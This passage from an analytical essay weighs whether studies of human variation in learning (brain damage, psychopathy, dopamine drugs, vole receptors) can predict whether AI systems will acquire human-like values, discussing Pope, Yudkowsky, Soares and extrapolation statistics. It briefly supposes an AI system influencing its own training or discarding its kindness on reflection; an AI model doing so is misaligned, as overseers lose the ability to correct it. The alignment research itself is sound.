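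This is weak evidence that unusual learning causes unusual values, because the diagnosis selects people by their values. Suppose that 1% of people have psychopathy, and that half of them learn unusually poorly from punishment, compared with 10% of everyone else. Poor learning would then be five times as common in psychopathy, but only about 5% of poor learners would have the condition, and the rest would have fairly ordinary values. Crime, drug use and imprisonment could also affect how offenders play these games.

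Drug treatment has a clearer starting date. Parkinson's disease destroys cells that make dopamine, and doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, which activate dopamine receptors directly. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) assessed 3,090 patients for compulsive gambling, buying, sexual behaviour and binge eating. Of the patients who took an agonist, 17.1% had at least one of these problems, compared with 6.9% of the others. Doctors had not assigned the drugs at random, and patients on agonists tend to be younger, but their odds of having such a problem were still about 2.7 times higher after the study adjusted for such differences.

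Most patients on agonists, about 83%, had none of the four problems. The drugs also act on people whose values formed decades earlier. A patient might gamble away his savings, feel ashamed of it and stop when his doctor lowers the dose. Such a patient has not come to believe that gambling is worthwhile, and his considered values may not have changed at all, even though his behaviour changed a lot. Under shard theory, the urge to gamble is a context-triggered influence on decisions, so whether it counts as a new value depends on how long it lasts.

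A possible mechanism shows why it matters which part of learning changes. Michael Frank and colleagues reported in 2004 that Parkinson's patients on dopamine medication learned better from good outcomes than from bad ones, and that the reverse was true when they were off it. Suppose a gamble pays 1 with probability *p* and otherwise nothing. Let α⁺ be the learning rate after good surprises and α⁻ the rate after bad ones. The learner's average expectation, *V*, settles where the upward and downward corrections balance:

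*p*α⁺(1 − *V*) = (1 − *p*)α⁻*V*

so

*V* = *p*α⁺ / (*p*α⁺ + (1 − *p*)α⁻)

If *p* is 0.4 and the two rates are equal, *V* is 0.4. Quadrupling both rates leaves *V* at 0.4, although the expectation fluctuates more. Quadrupling only α⁺ raises *V* to about 0.73. If a ticket costs 0.5, the first two learners will come to avoid the gamble and the third will come to like it.

The preference depends little on the overall learning rate, but it does depend on the balance between the rates for wins and losses. People could differ tenfold in how fast they learn and still agree about the gamble, as long as each learned equally from wins and losses. A study of those people would find that learning rates hardly matter. This would be true of overall speed, but the study couldn't detect the effect of the balance because everyone in it had the same balance.

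### Pair bonds in voles

Animal experiments avoid some of these confounds because researchers decide which animals to change. Prairie voles form lasting bonds with a mate, while the closely related meadow voles usually don't. To test for a bond, researchers let a vole choose between its partner and a stranger and record how long it huddles with each. A lasting preference for one partner fits this report's definition of a value, though it is much simpler than most human values.

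In 2004, Miranda Lim and colleagues used a virus to add copies of one gene to the forebrain of male meadow voles. The gene codes for a vasopressin receptor. Vasopressin is a hormone that also acts as a signal in the brain. Prairie voles naturally have many of these receptors in the ventral pallidum, part of the reward circuitry, and meadow voles have few. Unlike untreated males, the treated males came to prefer their partners.

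So changing one receptor in one brain region was enough to produce a preference that the species normally lacks. The animals could already recognise individuals and learn from reward, and the extra receptor presumably made a familiar partner more rewarding. The gene does not control monogamy by itself. Researchers had linked a stretch of DNA near the gene to bonding in prairie voles, but Sabine Fink and colleagues found in 2006 that many vole species that do not form bonds also have it.

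Kristen Berendzen and colleagues (2023) got the opposite result with another receptor. In earlier experiments, drugs that block the receptor for oxytocin, a hormone closely related to vasopressin, had prevented prairie voles from bonding. Berendzen and colleagues edited the receptor's gene so that voles lacked a working receptor from conception. Males and females still formed bonds, and mothers still gave birth and nursed their young.

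One explanation is that a vole that develops without the receptor comes to rely on other signals, whereas a drug blocks the receptor too suddenly for the brain to adjust. Another is that the drugs also affected other receptors. The first explanation resembles the one for people who have never felt pain. But the brain does not always adapt better to an early loss, since prefrontal damage in infancy had worse moral consequences than the same damage in adulthood. A developing brain may be able to replace a missing signal more easily than a region it needs for learning from any signal.

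### Whether it matters which feature changes

The table compares the cases.

| Case | What changed | Apparent effect on values | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blindness from birth | Visual experience and the rewards it triggers | Little | Mostly a change in experience |
| One hemisphere | About half the cortex | Little, on tests of emotion and empathy | Researchers selected people who functioned well |
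| No pain from birth | One source of punishment | Somewhat weaker reactions to others' pain when cues are few | Tests of empathy cover only some values |
| Early prefrontal damage | A region involved in learning from consequences | Large | Few cases, some of which came to notice through bad behaviour |
| Psychopathy | Learning from punishment while pursuing reward | Large | The diagnosis selects people by their values |
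| Dopamine agonists | Dopamine signalling in adults | Compulsions in a minority | Behaviour may change without values |
| Meadow voles with added vasopressin receptors | One receptor in the reward circuitry | New preference for a partner | One simple preference |
| Prairie voles without oxytocin receptors | One receptor throughout life | Bonds still form | Other signals may compensate |

The size of a change does not predict its effect in these cases. Losing a hemisphere seems to matter less than losing part of the frontal lobes, and changing one receptor has a large effect in one species of vole and little in another. A better guess is that values change little when one signal is lost but others carry similar information, and change more when what is rewarding changes or when rewards and punishments affect learning differently. If so, Pope's argument from blindness supports P3 for some features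 of the learning process but not for reward circuitry as a whole.

Selection could produce much of the same pattern among the human cases, because the hemispherectomy studies recruited people who were doing well, while psychopathy is diagnosed only in people who are not. Selection cannot explain the difference between the two vole experiments, or why childhood damage outside the frontal lobes had milder social effects. Still, it is easy to find a rule that fits eight cases after seeing how they turned out. The vole experiments suggest a way to test this one. If bonding survives the loss of the oxytocin receptor because vasopressin has a similar effect, prairie voles that lack both kinds of receptor should bond much less readily than voles that lack only one.

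## How artificial learners differ from the human sample

The patients and voles described above differed from others of their kind in one or two features, whereas an artificial learner may differ from people in nearly every feature at once. The fourth premise of the argument from human variation (P4) is that machines differ from people in the same respects as people differ from each other, but to a greater degree. We can check this feature by feature.

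### Three systems compared with people

A language model first learns to predict the next fragment of text in a huge collection of writing. People, or other models that imitate their judgements, then rate its answers, and developers train it to make highly rated answers more likely. Developers also reward correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, which a computer can check. As Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem*, human judgement enters at every stage, from choosing the data to overseeing the finished system.

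Other systems learn from reward alone, inside a simulation. AlphaGo Zero, a program by the AI company DeepMind, learned the board game Go without seeing any human games. It played against itself, and its reward depended only on whether it won.

A system modelled on the brain is still hypothetical. Suppose engineers copied the layout of the cortex and the reward circuitry as well as they understood them, and gave the system a simulated body.

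| Feature | People | Language model | Reward-only agent | Brain-like system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Size and proportions vary; main parts constant | Stack of similar layers | Network of the developer's choice | Rough copy of the brain |
| Update rule | Probably constant, though learning rates vary | Gradient descent | Usually gradient descent | Perhaps a copy of the brain's |
| Source of reward | Strengths vary; most kinds constant | Ratings and automatic checks | A score | Copied circuitry |
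| Timing of reward | Constant: throughout life | Mostly after learning to predict text | Throughout training | Throughout life |
| Training data | Upbringing varies; living in a physical world is constant | Mostly human text | Simulated events | Simulated or real senses |
| Body and needs | Details vary; need for food and sleep constant | None | None, or simulated | Simulated |
| Caregivers and peers | Quality varies; dependence in infancy constant | None, though people write the text and rate the answers | None, or other agents | Possible |

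P4 fits some of these features well. People differ in brain size, learning rate and how much they enjoy sugar, and a machine could lie further along any of these scales. But many of the features in the table do not vary among people at all. Nobody has grown up without a body that needs food, and no infant survives without someone to look after it. P4 is false for these features, and comparisons between people cannot give a slope for them.

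Reward works differently in people and language models. A child finds her mother's praise rewarding only because her own brain responds to it that way. When people rate a language model's answer, the developers' training code turns the rating directly into a change in the weights, so the model doesn't have to find approval rewarding for the rating to change it.

The timing of learning also differs. A child receives rewards while she is still forming her first concepts, whereas a language model usually gets most of its feedback after it has learned a great deal from text. If reward strengthens whatever thoughts are active at the time, as shard theory holds, late feedback would mostly strengthen or weaken tendencies the model already has. People also keep learning as they act, but developers usually stop updating a model's weights before release, and AlphaGo Zero learned only between games.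 In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), Pope calls separating learning from acting a choice, because developers could program a system to learn continuously.

The last three rows mostly concern experience, which the response function holds fixed. In practice, developers cannot hold it fixed when they compare a language model with a person, because they cannot give the model a human childhood. If the model's values turned out strange, the cause could be its learning process, its experience or both.

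"Artificial learners" is also a very broad category to base a premise on. The brain-like system would share most of the features that are constant among people. A language model shares few of them but learns from what people have written. AlphaGo Zero neither shares most of these features nor learns from human writing.

### Yudkowsky's tiny dot and Pope's reply

In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, an essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky draws a map of all possible minds on which humanity is a tiny dot. He argues that members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ very much. Evolution also preserves genes that many other genes depend on, because a mutation in one of them tends to break everything that relies on it. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* makes the same point about human brains, which all have a cortex, a cerebellum and a thalamus.

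Yudkowsky's main conclusion is that we should not generalise about all minds. If a design can take up to a trillion bits to specify, a claim about every mind has about 2^1,000,000,000,000 chances to be false. This is a good reason to distrust such claims, but it does not show that a particular machine will have unfamiliar values. Developers do not pick at random from all possible designs, so the number of designs with some property is weak evidence of how likely they are to build one. The warning also applies to pessimists, because "no machine will come to have human-like values" is a claim about every machine.

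Yudkowsky repeated the picture on a podcast in 2023, comparing people to cars of the same make and engine in slightly different colours. Pope called the picture "extremely misleading". He argued that real data with many dimensions nearly always lie on a thin subset of the space, with vast gaps between the occupied parts, and that the same is true of the minds people could build soon. Researchers have tried many alternatives to current AI training methods, including networks that edit their own weights, and most have not worked very well. They arrived at a recipe similar to the brain's without trying to copy it. The system learns mainly by prediction, and a smaller amount of reinforcement directs what it does.

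Pope is right that volume is a poor guide to similarity. In a space with 1,000 features, each running from 0 to 1, a group that covers 90% of the range of every feature occupies only 0.9^1000 of the volume, or about 2 parts in 10^46. That is too little to see on a map drawn by volume. So humans' tiny share of mind space does not by itself show that machines are far from them.

But a thin subset can be long. The diagonal of the same space is a line with no volume, yet it runs from the corner where every feature is 0 to the corner where every feature is 1. If all buildable minds lay on that line, people could still be at one end and machines at the other. Pope therefore needs to claim that people and machines are close together, in addition to the claim about dimension.

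Developers of powerful AI rely mostly on human text for training data, especially Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. Pope expects this to make AI systems more like people than their learning processes alone would. He also thinks that human minds are spread widely across the region of likely future minds, because people's experiences are so diverse.

This is probably the strongest part of his reply, but it applies only to systems that learn from people, so it does not bring AlphaGo Zero any closer to the human sample. It also relies on similar experience rather than on tolerance of differences in the learning process, so it would not support P5 even if it were entirely correct. Human text describes cruelty as well as kindness. A model that predicts it well has to represent both, and its later training affects which it displays.

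Pope's description of the shared recipe is also slightly out of date. Since 2023, developers have used reinforcement learning much more, particularly on tasks with checkable answers. Human text may influence a model less as more of its training relies on rewards that no person gave.

### Whether similar networks have similar values

Pope cites two results to show that, once the learning process and data are fixed, the resulting minds vary little. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) joined parts of separately trained networks. Two networks may represent the same images with quite different lists of numbers, because chance events in training can rotate or rescale the whole representation. The angles between the representations change much less, so Moschella and colleagues chose a set of reference examples, called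 anchors, and described every other example by its similarity to each anchor. For example, a photograph of a wolf might be very similar to one of a particular husky, fairly similar to one of a fox and unlike one of a teapot. A second network can use this description even if its own numbers differ.

The anchor method worked surprisingly well without further training. A classifier that had learned to judge English product reviews scored about 90 out of 100 with its own English network and 83 with a Spanish one. Without the anchors, it scored 44 with the Spanish network. The results were worse on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Networks that used the method scored between 73 and 82 with their own classifiers and between 31 and 62 with classifiers from other networks.

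Differences in architecture seemed to matter. Three of the four image networks were variants of one design, the vision transformer. Stitched combinations of these three averaged about 52, while combinations that included the fourth averaged about 41. Moschella and colleagues suspect that they used too few anchors for the fourth network, so we can't be sure that its architecture was the cause. Their method also assumes that the networks learned from similar tasks and data, which is a fairly large assumption when comparing a person with a machine.

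The other result comes from Li, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True*. They trained an image classifier normally and recorded its weights during training. They then found the 40 directions in which the weights had moved most, reset the weights to their starting values and trained again, allowing movement only in those directions. On CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled images, networks with up to 28.5 million weights did about as well as they did after ordinary training. Pope describes the result as training an ImageNet classifier with 40 parameters out of nearly 30 million. In the 2021 version of the work, those figures are for CIFAR-100, and the ImageNet classifier needed 120 directions. The difference hardly affects his argument, since 120 is also tiny compared with millions.

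A more serious problem is that the 40 directions came from a complete or partial run of ordinary training. Earlier researchers had chosen directions at random, and Li and colleagues report that one small network trained this way reached only 58% accuracy with 7,982 directions, compared with 84% after normal training. With 15 directions taken from its own normal training, the network reached 85%. So a few directions are enough if the right ones are already known. Another network, with different data or a different starting point, may need a different set, so the small number of directions does not show that all networks end up in the same place.

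Neither experiment measured values, and similar representations do not guarantee similar values. Let *z* be a list of numbers that represents a situation, and let a learner score the situation as:

score = *w* · *z*

Here *w* contains the weight that the learner gives to each number in *z*. A second learner could have the same *z* but use −*w*, and so rank every situation in the opposite order. Someone who wants to comfort a grieving friend and someone who wants to hurt him both need to understand what he is feeling. The stitching experiments illustrate this separation between representations and how they are used, because the same network can supply representations to classifiers trained for different tasks. Low dimension does not prevent the reversal either, since a single dimension is enough to go from *w* to −*w*.

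Shared representations could still make shared values easier to produce. Pope's reasoning about genetic fitness implies that a machine that cannot represent another person's welfare cannot learn to care about it. A language model trained on human text can probably represent it, so the remaining question is whether later training attaches any importance to the concept.

### Whether empathy depends on human architecture

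In 2022, Pope was answering Nate Soares's worry about a sharp left turn. Soares thinks that caring about others depends on details that a machine is unlikely to share. He suggests that people model others with much of the same machinery they use to model themselves, so imagining a friend burning her hand can trigger something like pain. Evolution may have arrived at this arrangement because a brain that can already model one human needs few changes to model another.

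An AI system might have no single process that corresponds to pain. Several parts of it might serve the functions that pain serves in people, and it might represent humans in a very different format from the one it uses for itself. Thinking about a person's burned hand would then only give it accurate predictions. Soares does not claim that this will certainly happen, but offers it as one example of how a learner with a different architecture could respond differently to the same training, which would mean that the response function is not flat.

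He adds that empathy is only one way of getting along with others. An agent could also win allies by building a reputation for honesty or by making its reasoning easy to inspect. Agents that do adopt some of their partners' goals could still differ in how many they adopt, how long they stay patient and what they count as cheating. A system that reflects on its own values might also discard some of them. For example, a system that is kind only when it can see a smiling person might notice the inconsistency and either extend its kindness to people it cannot see or decide that the kindness was a mistake.

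People who have never felt pain provide a partial test of Soares's idea about empathy. Many of them show concern for others although they have no pain of their own to reuse, so human concern does not seem to depend entirely on the mechanism Soares describes. But their reactions were weaker in some tests, and their concern may depend on the rest of the human architecture, which they still have, including circuits that make company rewarding.

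Soares's hypothesis is hard to apply to language models. A model uses the same weights to predict what every character in a text will do, including the assistant that its developers train it to play, so it may well represent itself and others in similar formats. But its training does not penalize it when a character suffers. If empathy requires both a shared format and something that makes imagined suffering unpleasant, a language model might have only the shared format.

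Soares's argument is more convincing about the details than about the overall outcome. With so many details to fill in, an AI system's kindness would probably not match a person's exactly. Whether it would still be recognisable as kindness depends on how much each detail affects the outcome, and on this question both Soares and most of the optimistic replies rely on plausible stories rather than measurements.

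### A person with a dog's brain

Defenders of shard theory also expect some differences in architecture to change values. Lawrence Chan summarized the account of Pope and colleagues in nine theses, one of which is that value formation is "relatively architecture independent". In 2024, Rishika, a recent cognitive science graduate, questioned this in a post about whether the theory is true of humans. She wrote that dogs have most of the same brain parts as people, but a dog with a person's experiences would probably still have quite different values.

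A commenter named Martin objected that the comparison makes little sense, because a dog's experiences depend in large part on its having a dog's body and brain. For example, people can't chase their tails, because they have none. Rishika then asked him whether a human who somehow had a dog's brain would grow up with different values in some respects.

Martin agreed that shard theory predicts this, and gave two reasons. A dog's brain has different reward circuits, for instance for the smell and taste of food, so different experiences would be reinforcing. It also has different capabilities. Even if it had human reward circuits, its smaller cortex might prevent the person from learning to read, and someone who never reads has no chance to learn to value reading.

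So architecture affects values in two ways:

- architecture → reward signals → reinforced experiences → values
- architecture → capabilities → reinforced experiences → values

Martin concluded that value formation is independent of architecture only if reward signals and capabilities stay the same. His example, from Chan's summary, was two large networks of different designs that receive the same training data in the same order. He also argued that once we know what a learner can do, we learn little more about its values from its architecture. For example, deafness should affect someone's values in the same way whether the fault is in the ear or in the brain.

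The evidence on blindness is a mild problem for this last claim, because the cause of a child's blindness seems to affect how well the child understands other minds. Martin could reply that children with neural damage may have lost other capabilities too. But if every unexpected effect of architecture counts as a hidden difference in capabilities, the claim becomes very hard to test.

Rishika thought they disagreed only about degree. But Martin's concession matters a lot for P5, because he wants to hold rewards and capabilities constant, and artificial learners differ from people in both. Language models get rewards that no person gets, and can do some things far better than people and others far worse. By his account, a machine with an exotic architecture might still acquire human-like values if its rewards and capabilities were human-like, but a machine with a nearly human architecture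 and very different rewards probably would not.

### The convex-hull test

King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, recommend using the convex hull to test whether a new case lies outside the data. The hull is the smallest region that contains all the observed points and the straight line between any two points in the region. With one feature, it runs from the lowest observed value to the highest. With two, it is a polygon, like a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. A prediction is interpolation if the new point falls inside the hull and extrapolation if it falls outside.

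A case can lie within the observed range of every feature and still be outside the hull. Suppose we score three learners from 0 to 1 on learning rate and sensitivity to reward, and they lie at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). A new learner at (0.4, 0.4) is inside the triangle they form. One at (0.9, 0.9) is outside it, because no learner in the sample combines a high learning rate with high sensitivity.

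King and Zeng applied the test to data on countries, with a handful of variables such as infant mortality and openness to trade. They found that predicting what would have happened if Canada had become an autocracy in 1996 requires extrapolation, because no autocracy in the data was similar enough to Canada in other respects. Making the same prediction for Poland in 1990 does not require extrapolation.

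They also proved why distance is dangerous. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be two models that agree at the centre of the data, and suppose that their predictions change by at most *L*₁ and *L*₂ for each unit of distance. Then:

|*m*₁(*x*) − *m*₂(*x*)| ≤ (*L*₁ + *L*₂) × distance of *x* from the centre

If both limits are 1, the models can disagree by at most 0.4 at a distance of 0.2, which was one human standard deviation in the earlier examples. At a distance of 2, they can disagree by as much as 4. These are upper bounds, so the models may still agree far from the data. The proof doesn't cover sudden jumps, such as the step function described earlier, which can make extrapolation fail even a short distance from the data.

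The hull test becomes nearly useless when there are many features. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball with *d* dimensions. For large *d*, a new point will almost certainly fall outside the hull unless the number of observed points exceeds roughly:

2^(*d*/2) / *d*

With 100 features, this is about 11 trillion, more than a thousand times the number of people alive. The reason is that nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies close to its boundary, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also describes. In a 100-dimensional ball, the outermost 5% of the radius contains over 99% of the volume. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that if a sample has fewer observations than features, a new point will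 almost never be inside the hull.

Balestriero and colleagues found the same with real images. They used a trained network to extract features from ImageNet photographs, then checked how many new photographs fell inside the hull of a million training photographs. About 90% did with 10 features, but only about 1% did with 30. Image classifiers still perform well on new photographs, so a photograph's position outside the hull does not predict that a classifier will get it wrong. The test is also unreliable for thin subsets of the kind Pope describes, because new points usually fell outside the hull even when all the data lay on a single bent line that wound through many dimensions.

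If we measured enough features of her brain, the next baby born would probably lie outside the hull of everyone now alive, but we would still expect her to acquire recognisably human values. The test therefore doesn't distinguish her from AlphaGo Zero, although the difference between them is important.

A measure of distance works better. King and Zeng suggest dividing the difference between two cases on each feature by that feature's range in the data, then averaging over the features. By this measure, the baby would be close to many people. But the measure is undefined for features that all people share, because their range is zero. The hull test does give an answer for these features, but it is too crude. Every person is made of living cells, so a silicon machine is outside the human hull no matter how closely it resembles people in other ways.

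If the material makes no difference to values, this failure is irrelevant. King and Zeng warn that including variables that do not belong in the relationship can lead researchers to see extrapolation where there is none. We need to measure distance along the features that affect values. Suppose the outcome can change by at most *b*ₖ for each unit of feature *k*, and that a machine differs from a typical person by Δₖ on that feature. Then the total change in the outcome is at most:

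*b*₁|Δ₁| + *b*₂|Δ₂| + *b*₃|Δ₃| + …

A machine could differ from people by 10 units on each of 50 features and still have the same values as people, if *b* is 0 for all of those features. If *b* is 3 for some other feature, a machine that differs by only 2 units on that feature could have values 6 units away from people's.

Critics of the hull test proposed alternatives that use stronger assumptions. King and Zeng (2009) accept in their reply, *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, that their own measures may be too cautious if such assumptions are correct, but they argue that researchers are usually not certain of them. Martin's version of shard theory is an assumption of this kind. If it is right, we can ignore differences in architecture once we have accounted for rewards and capabilities. That would remove the architecture row from the table, but language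 models and AlphaGo Zero would still both be well outside the human range on the source of reward. To estimate *b* for features that never vary among people, researchers would have to change those features in learners that they can build.

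## When a finding can be carried beyond the observed range

P5, the last premise of the argument from human variation, requires value formation to stay insensitive to differences much larger than those among people. Studying more people cannot test this premise, but scientists often predict successfully beyond what they have observed. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, give the example of measuring the strength of gravity in a laboratory on Earth and then calculating how much energy a rocket needs to reach space. Predicting a drug's effect on infants from tests on adults is much riskier, because nobody fully understands how the drug works.

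Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that researchers mostly write about "threats" to such predictions and seldom about the assumptions that would justify them. Listing threats looks more prudent, because stating an assumption invites others to look for ways it could fail. Range restriction is one such threat, but a defender of P5 has to state an assumption about learning systems that would justify the prediction. At least four kinds of assumption could do this.

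### A known mechanism

Engineers can do the rocket calculation without having launched a rocket before because they know the law that relates gravity to distance, and the same law holds at every height.

The earlier formula for what a learner expects from a gamble can be extended in a similar way. It depends on the ratio between the learning rates for good and bad surprises. For a gamble that pays 1 with a probability of 40%, a learner with a ratio of 100 to 1 will come to expect about 0.99. We can predict this without finding a person with such a ratio, as long as the learner updates its expectations as the formula assumes. A known mechanism can also count against P5, as it does here, because this learner would pay 0.9 for a ticket worth 0.4 on average.

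Even a well-understood mechanism can change when someone intervenes. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott recounts a case from Daniel Steel's *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book on extrapolation in biology and social science. A government irrigation project let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first nearly everyone benefited. But landowners had to harvest quickly to plant the next crop, and renting combine harvesters was cheaper than hiring their neighbours. The poorer villagers lost wages, and the rich had less reason to hold the feasts and pay the bonuses that had secured their labour. Someone who understood the old village economy perfectly could still have made the wrong forecast, because the project changed how that economy worked.

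An AI system that can influence its own training might change the process that formed its values. We also have no law of value formation as well tested as the law of gravity. Shard theory is one proposed mechanism, but rival theories lead to different predictions about machines.

### A relation that holds across environments

Researchers who do not know the mechanism can look for a relation that stays the same when conditions change. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical method. In one example, they used data on 4,739 American pupils to study what causes people to get a university degree. They split the pupils into those who lived within 10 miles of a four-year college and those further away. If a set of factors includes all the direct causes of getting a degree, pupils who are alike on those factors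 should have the same chance of a degree in both groups.

The method tests every combination of factors, rejects those for which the relation differs between the groups, and draws only conclusions supported by all the remaining combinations. Here 1,565 of 8,192 combinations remained. Only two factors had a clear effect. A high test score made a degree more likely, and having a father without a degree made it less likely.

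Nobody could check those conclusions, but Peters and colleagues also tried the method on yeast, where they could check its predictions. They had measurements of the activity of 6,170 genes in normal yeast and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. The method identified eight pairs in which one gene seemed to affect another. They tested each prediction on a strain that lacked the first gene of the pair and had been kept out of the analysis. Six of the eight predictions were right, whereas random guesses would have been right about 9% of the time. So a relation that holds under some interventions can be a good guide to the results of new ones.

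Suppose children who find company rewarding come to value it, and this relation is equally strong in fishing villages, boarding schools and large cities. We would then have some reason to expect the same relation in a kind of community nobody had studied. Pope's argument from blindness has a similar form, since blind children have very unusual experiences and still acquire recognisably human values.

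But the environments have to differ in the right ways. If they are all identical, a relation can look invariant even if it is not causal. Human communities differ in many respects, but everyone in them has a human brain, so for this purpose they are a single environment.

The method also assumes that no intervention changes how the outcome responds to its causes. Peters and colleagues can predict a gene's activity after other genes are altered, but not after that gene itself is altered. Replacing a brain with an artificial network is more like altering that gene itself, because it may change how experience gives rise to values. They suggest an extension for data in which the outcome's response to its causes has changed in a few environments, but it works by finding a relation that holds in the remaining ones. It would in effect exclude the artificial network, which is the case we want to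 predict.

### Adjusting for measured differences

Pearl and Bareinboim study what they call transportability, the conditions under which the results of an experiment in one population apply to another. Their main example is a treatment tested in Los Angeles that researchers want to use in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, then:

effect in New York = sum over ages of (effect at that age in Los Angeles × share of New Yorkers of that age)

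For example, suppose the treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in younger people and 30 in older people. If 70% of people in Los Angeles are young, the average effect there is 16 points. If 40% of New Yorkers are young, the formula predicts 22 points for New York.

Now suppose the researchers recorded how well people speak the local language instead of their age. Language skill does not affect responses to the treatment, but it is related to age. If New Yorkers have different language skills because they are older, the researchers need to adjust the result. If ages are the same in both cities but New Yorkers learn the language younger, adjusting would introduce an error. The measurements could be the same in both cases, so the researchers need to know why the cities differ.

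Pearl and Bareinboim draw causal diagrams and mark every variable whose mechanism might differ between two populations. Leaving a variable unmarked is a claim that its mechanism is the same in both. If every variable is marked, nothing learned in one population carries over to the other.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, distinguishes three levels at which populations can differ, with examples from education:

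- The amounts can differ. Smaller classes may help pupils more when their teachers are good, and one place may have better teachers than another.
- The strength of an effect can differ. Good teachers may add more to the benefit of small classes in one place than in another.
- The structure can differ. A cause may have no route to the outcome at all in one of the places.

Adjusting for the amounts works only if the strengths and the structure are the same in both populations. For instance, extra lessons might help pupils in one population but harm them in another where classmates look down on anyone who needs extra help. Adjusting for the number of lessons would then make the prediction worse.

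Approval from other people can differ between a child and a language model at all three levels. The model may get more or less approval than a child, and each instance may change the model by a different amount than it would change a child. Approval also works through a different mechanism, since a rating changes the model's weights directly. Reweighting human data could correct only for the difference in how much approval each gets.

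The formula also needs data on every kind of case that occurs in the target population. If New York had residents over 90 and the Los Angeles trial had none, the sum would be missing an effect for them. Human data include no learners without bodies or without a human source of reward. Transportability is therefore most useful when the target contains familiar cases in new proportions. For P5, its main use is to make the assumptions explicit, since a defender has to say which mechanisms people and machines share.

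### Limits on how fast values can change

If a car leaves town at noon and never goes faster than 100 km/h, it must be within 200 km of town at two o'clock and within 500 km at five, whatever route it takes. The limit on its speed stays the same, but our uncertainty about its position grows every hour.

The earlier limit on how far a machine's values can lie from people's works in the same way. For a single feature with a slope of at most *L*, it becomes:

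|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*₀)| ≤ *L* × |*x* − *x*₀|

Suppose *L* is 0.1. A learner 2 units from the human average must have an outcome within 0.2 of the average person's, and a learner 20 units away must have one within 2. If we count a difference of 0.5 as small, the limit guarantees robustness out to a distance of 5, but beyond that the difference may or may not be small.

We need some reason to believe in the limit. Pfister and Bühlmann assume that the function is never steeper outside the observed range than it is somewhere inside it. In the simplest version of their method, we find the lowest and highest slopes in the data, *s*_min and *s*_max, and extend both from the edge of the data, *e*. At a distance *d* past the upper edge:

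*f*(*e*) + *s*_min × *d* ≤ *f*(*e* + *d*) ≤ *f*(*e*) + *s*_max × *d*

Suppose the slope varies between −0.1 and 0.3 among people and stays within those limits beyond the human range, and the outcome at the edge of that range is 0. One unit beyond the edge, the outcome must lie between −0.1 and 0.3, and four units beyond it, between −0.4 and 1.2. If the slope were the same throughout the human range, the two limits would coincide and we could extend the line.

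Pfister and Bühlmann suggest dividing the gap between the limits by the spread of the noise, and being cautious about predictions where the result exceeds 1. With a noise spread of 1, as in the earlier examples, that happens 2.5 units past the edge. Unlike plain distance, this score doesn't depend on features that make no difference to the outcome. But the data contain no slope to extend for features that never vary among people.

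A good fit within the data cannot replace the assumption needed to extrapolate. Pfister and Bühlmann fitted straight lines to two simulated data sets, one from a linear relation and one from a curved relation. The typical errors within the data were almost identical, at 0.31 and 0.30, but only the first line predicted well outside the data. Human studies that fit a single line have the same problem, because they estimate an average slope and the extrapolation method requires the steepest one.

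The assumption may also be a poor one for values. It fails for the cubic response function described earlier. If human variation extends only to 0.6, the method puts the outcome for an input of 2 at no more than about 1.7, when the true figure is 8. Canalized traits, which are stable only under familiar conditions, follow the same pattern. If natural selection made human value formation robust, the selection pressure applied only to the sorts of brains people actually have. A flat response among people would then be weak evidence of a flat response beyond the human range.

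### The extrapolator's circle

To use any of these assumptions, we have to know something about the machine, such as that it has the same mechanism or that its values cannot change too quickly. But people extrapolate because they cannot study the target well enough directly, and to show that the model resembles the target they seem to need the knowledge they lack. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle.

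Khosrowi gives an example. Suppose *X* causes *Y* through *Z* in one population, and we want to know whether it does so in another. We could check whether *X* causes *Z* and *Z* causes *Y* in the second population, but those checks would answer the question without any evidence from the first.

One response, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that a finding carries over unless we have a specific reason to doubt it. Trott points out the odd consequence that we can extrapolate more freely when we know less about two populations, because we then know of fewer differences between them. The argument from human variation has this problem if it relies on nobody having shown that a particular difference in architecture matters. Ignorance about how machines form values would then make the argument look stronger.

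Steel's solution is comparative process tracing, a term introduced in *Models and mechanisms*, a paper on extrapolating from animals to people. Researchers first work out the steps of the process in the model. They then compare the model with the target only at the steps where the two are likely to differ in ways that matter. Comparing late steps that every earlier effect must pass through is useful, because a match there suggests that earlier differences did not matter.

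Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison made by moulds that grow on food. It causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice, and nobody could ethically feed it to people to find out which animal they resemble. Trott describes how researchers compared the steps by which the poison acts in each species. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three, though faster in mice. In the second phase, mice made the poison harmless very effectively, while rats and humans did not. In living rats, the poison attached to DNA at particular places and caused a particular kind of mutation, which researchers also found in human cells in the laboratory. They concluded that rats were the better model, without having traced the whole process in a living person.

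The example also shows why it matters which step researchers compare. Anyone who looked only at the first phase would have concluded that mice were a good model for people. Pope's evidence that brains and language models have similar internal representations may likewise cover only an early step, since a cruel learner and a kind one could represent another person's suffering equally well. We would learn more by comparing what happens next, such as whether the thought of someone's suffering makes a plan less attractive.

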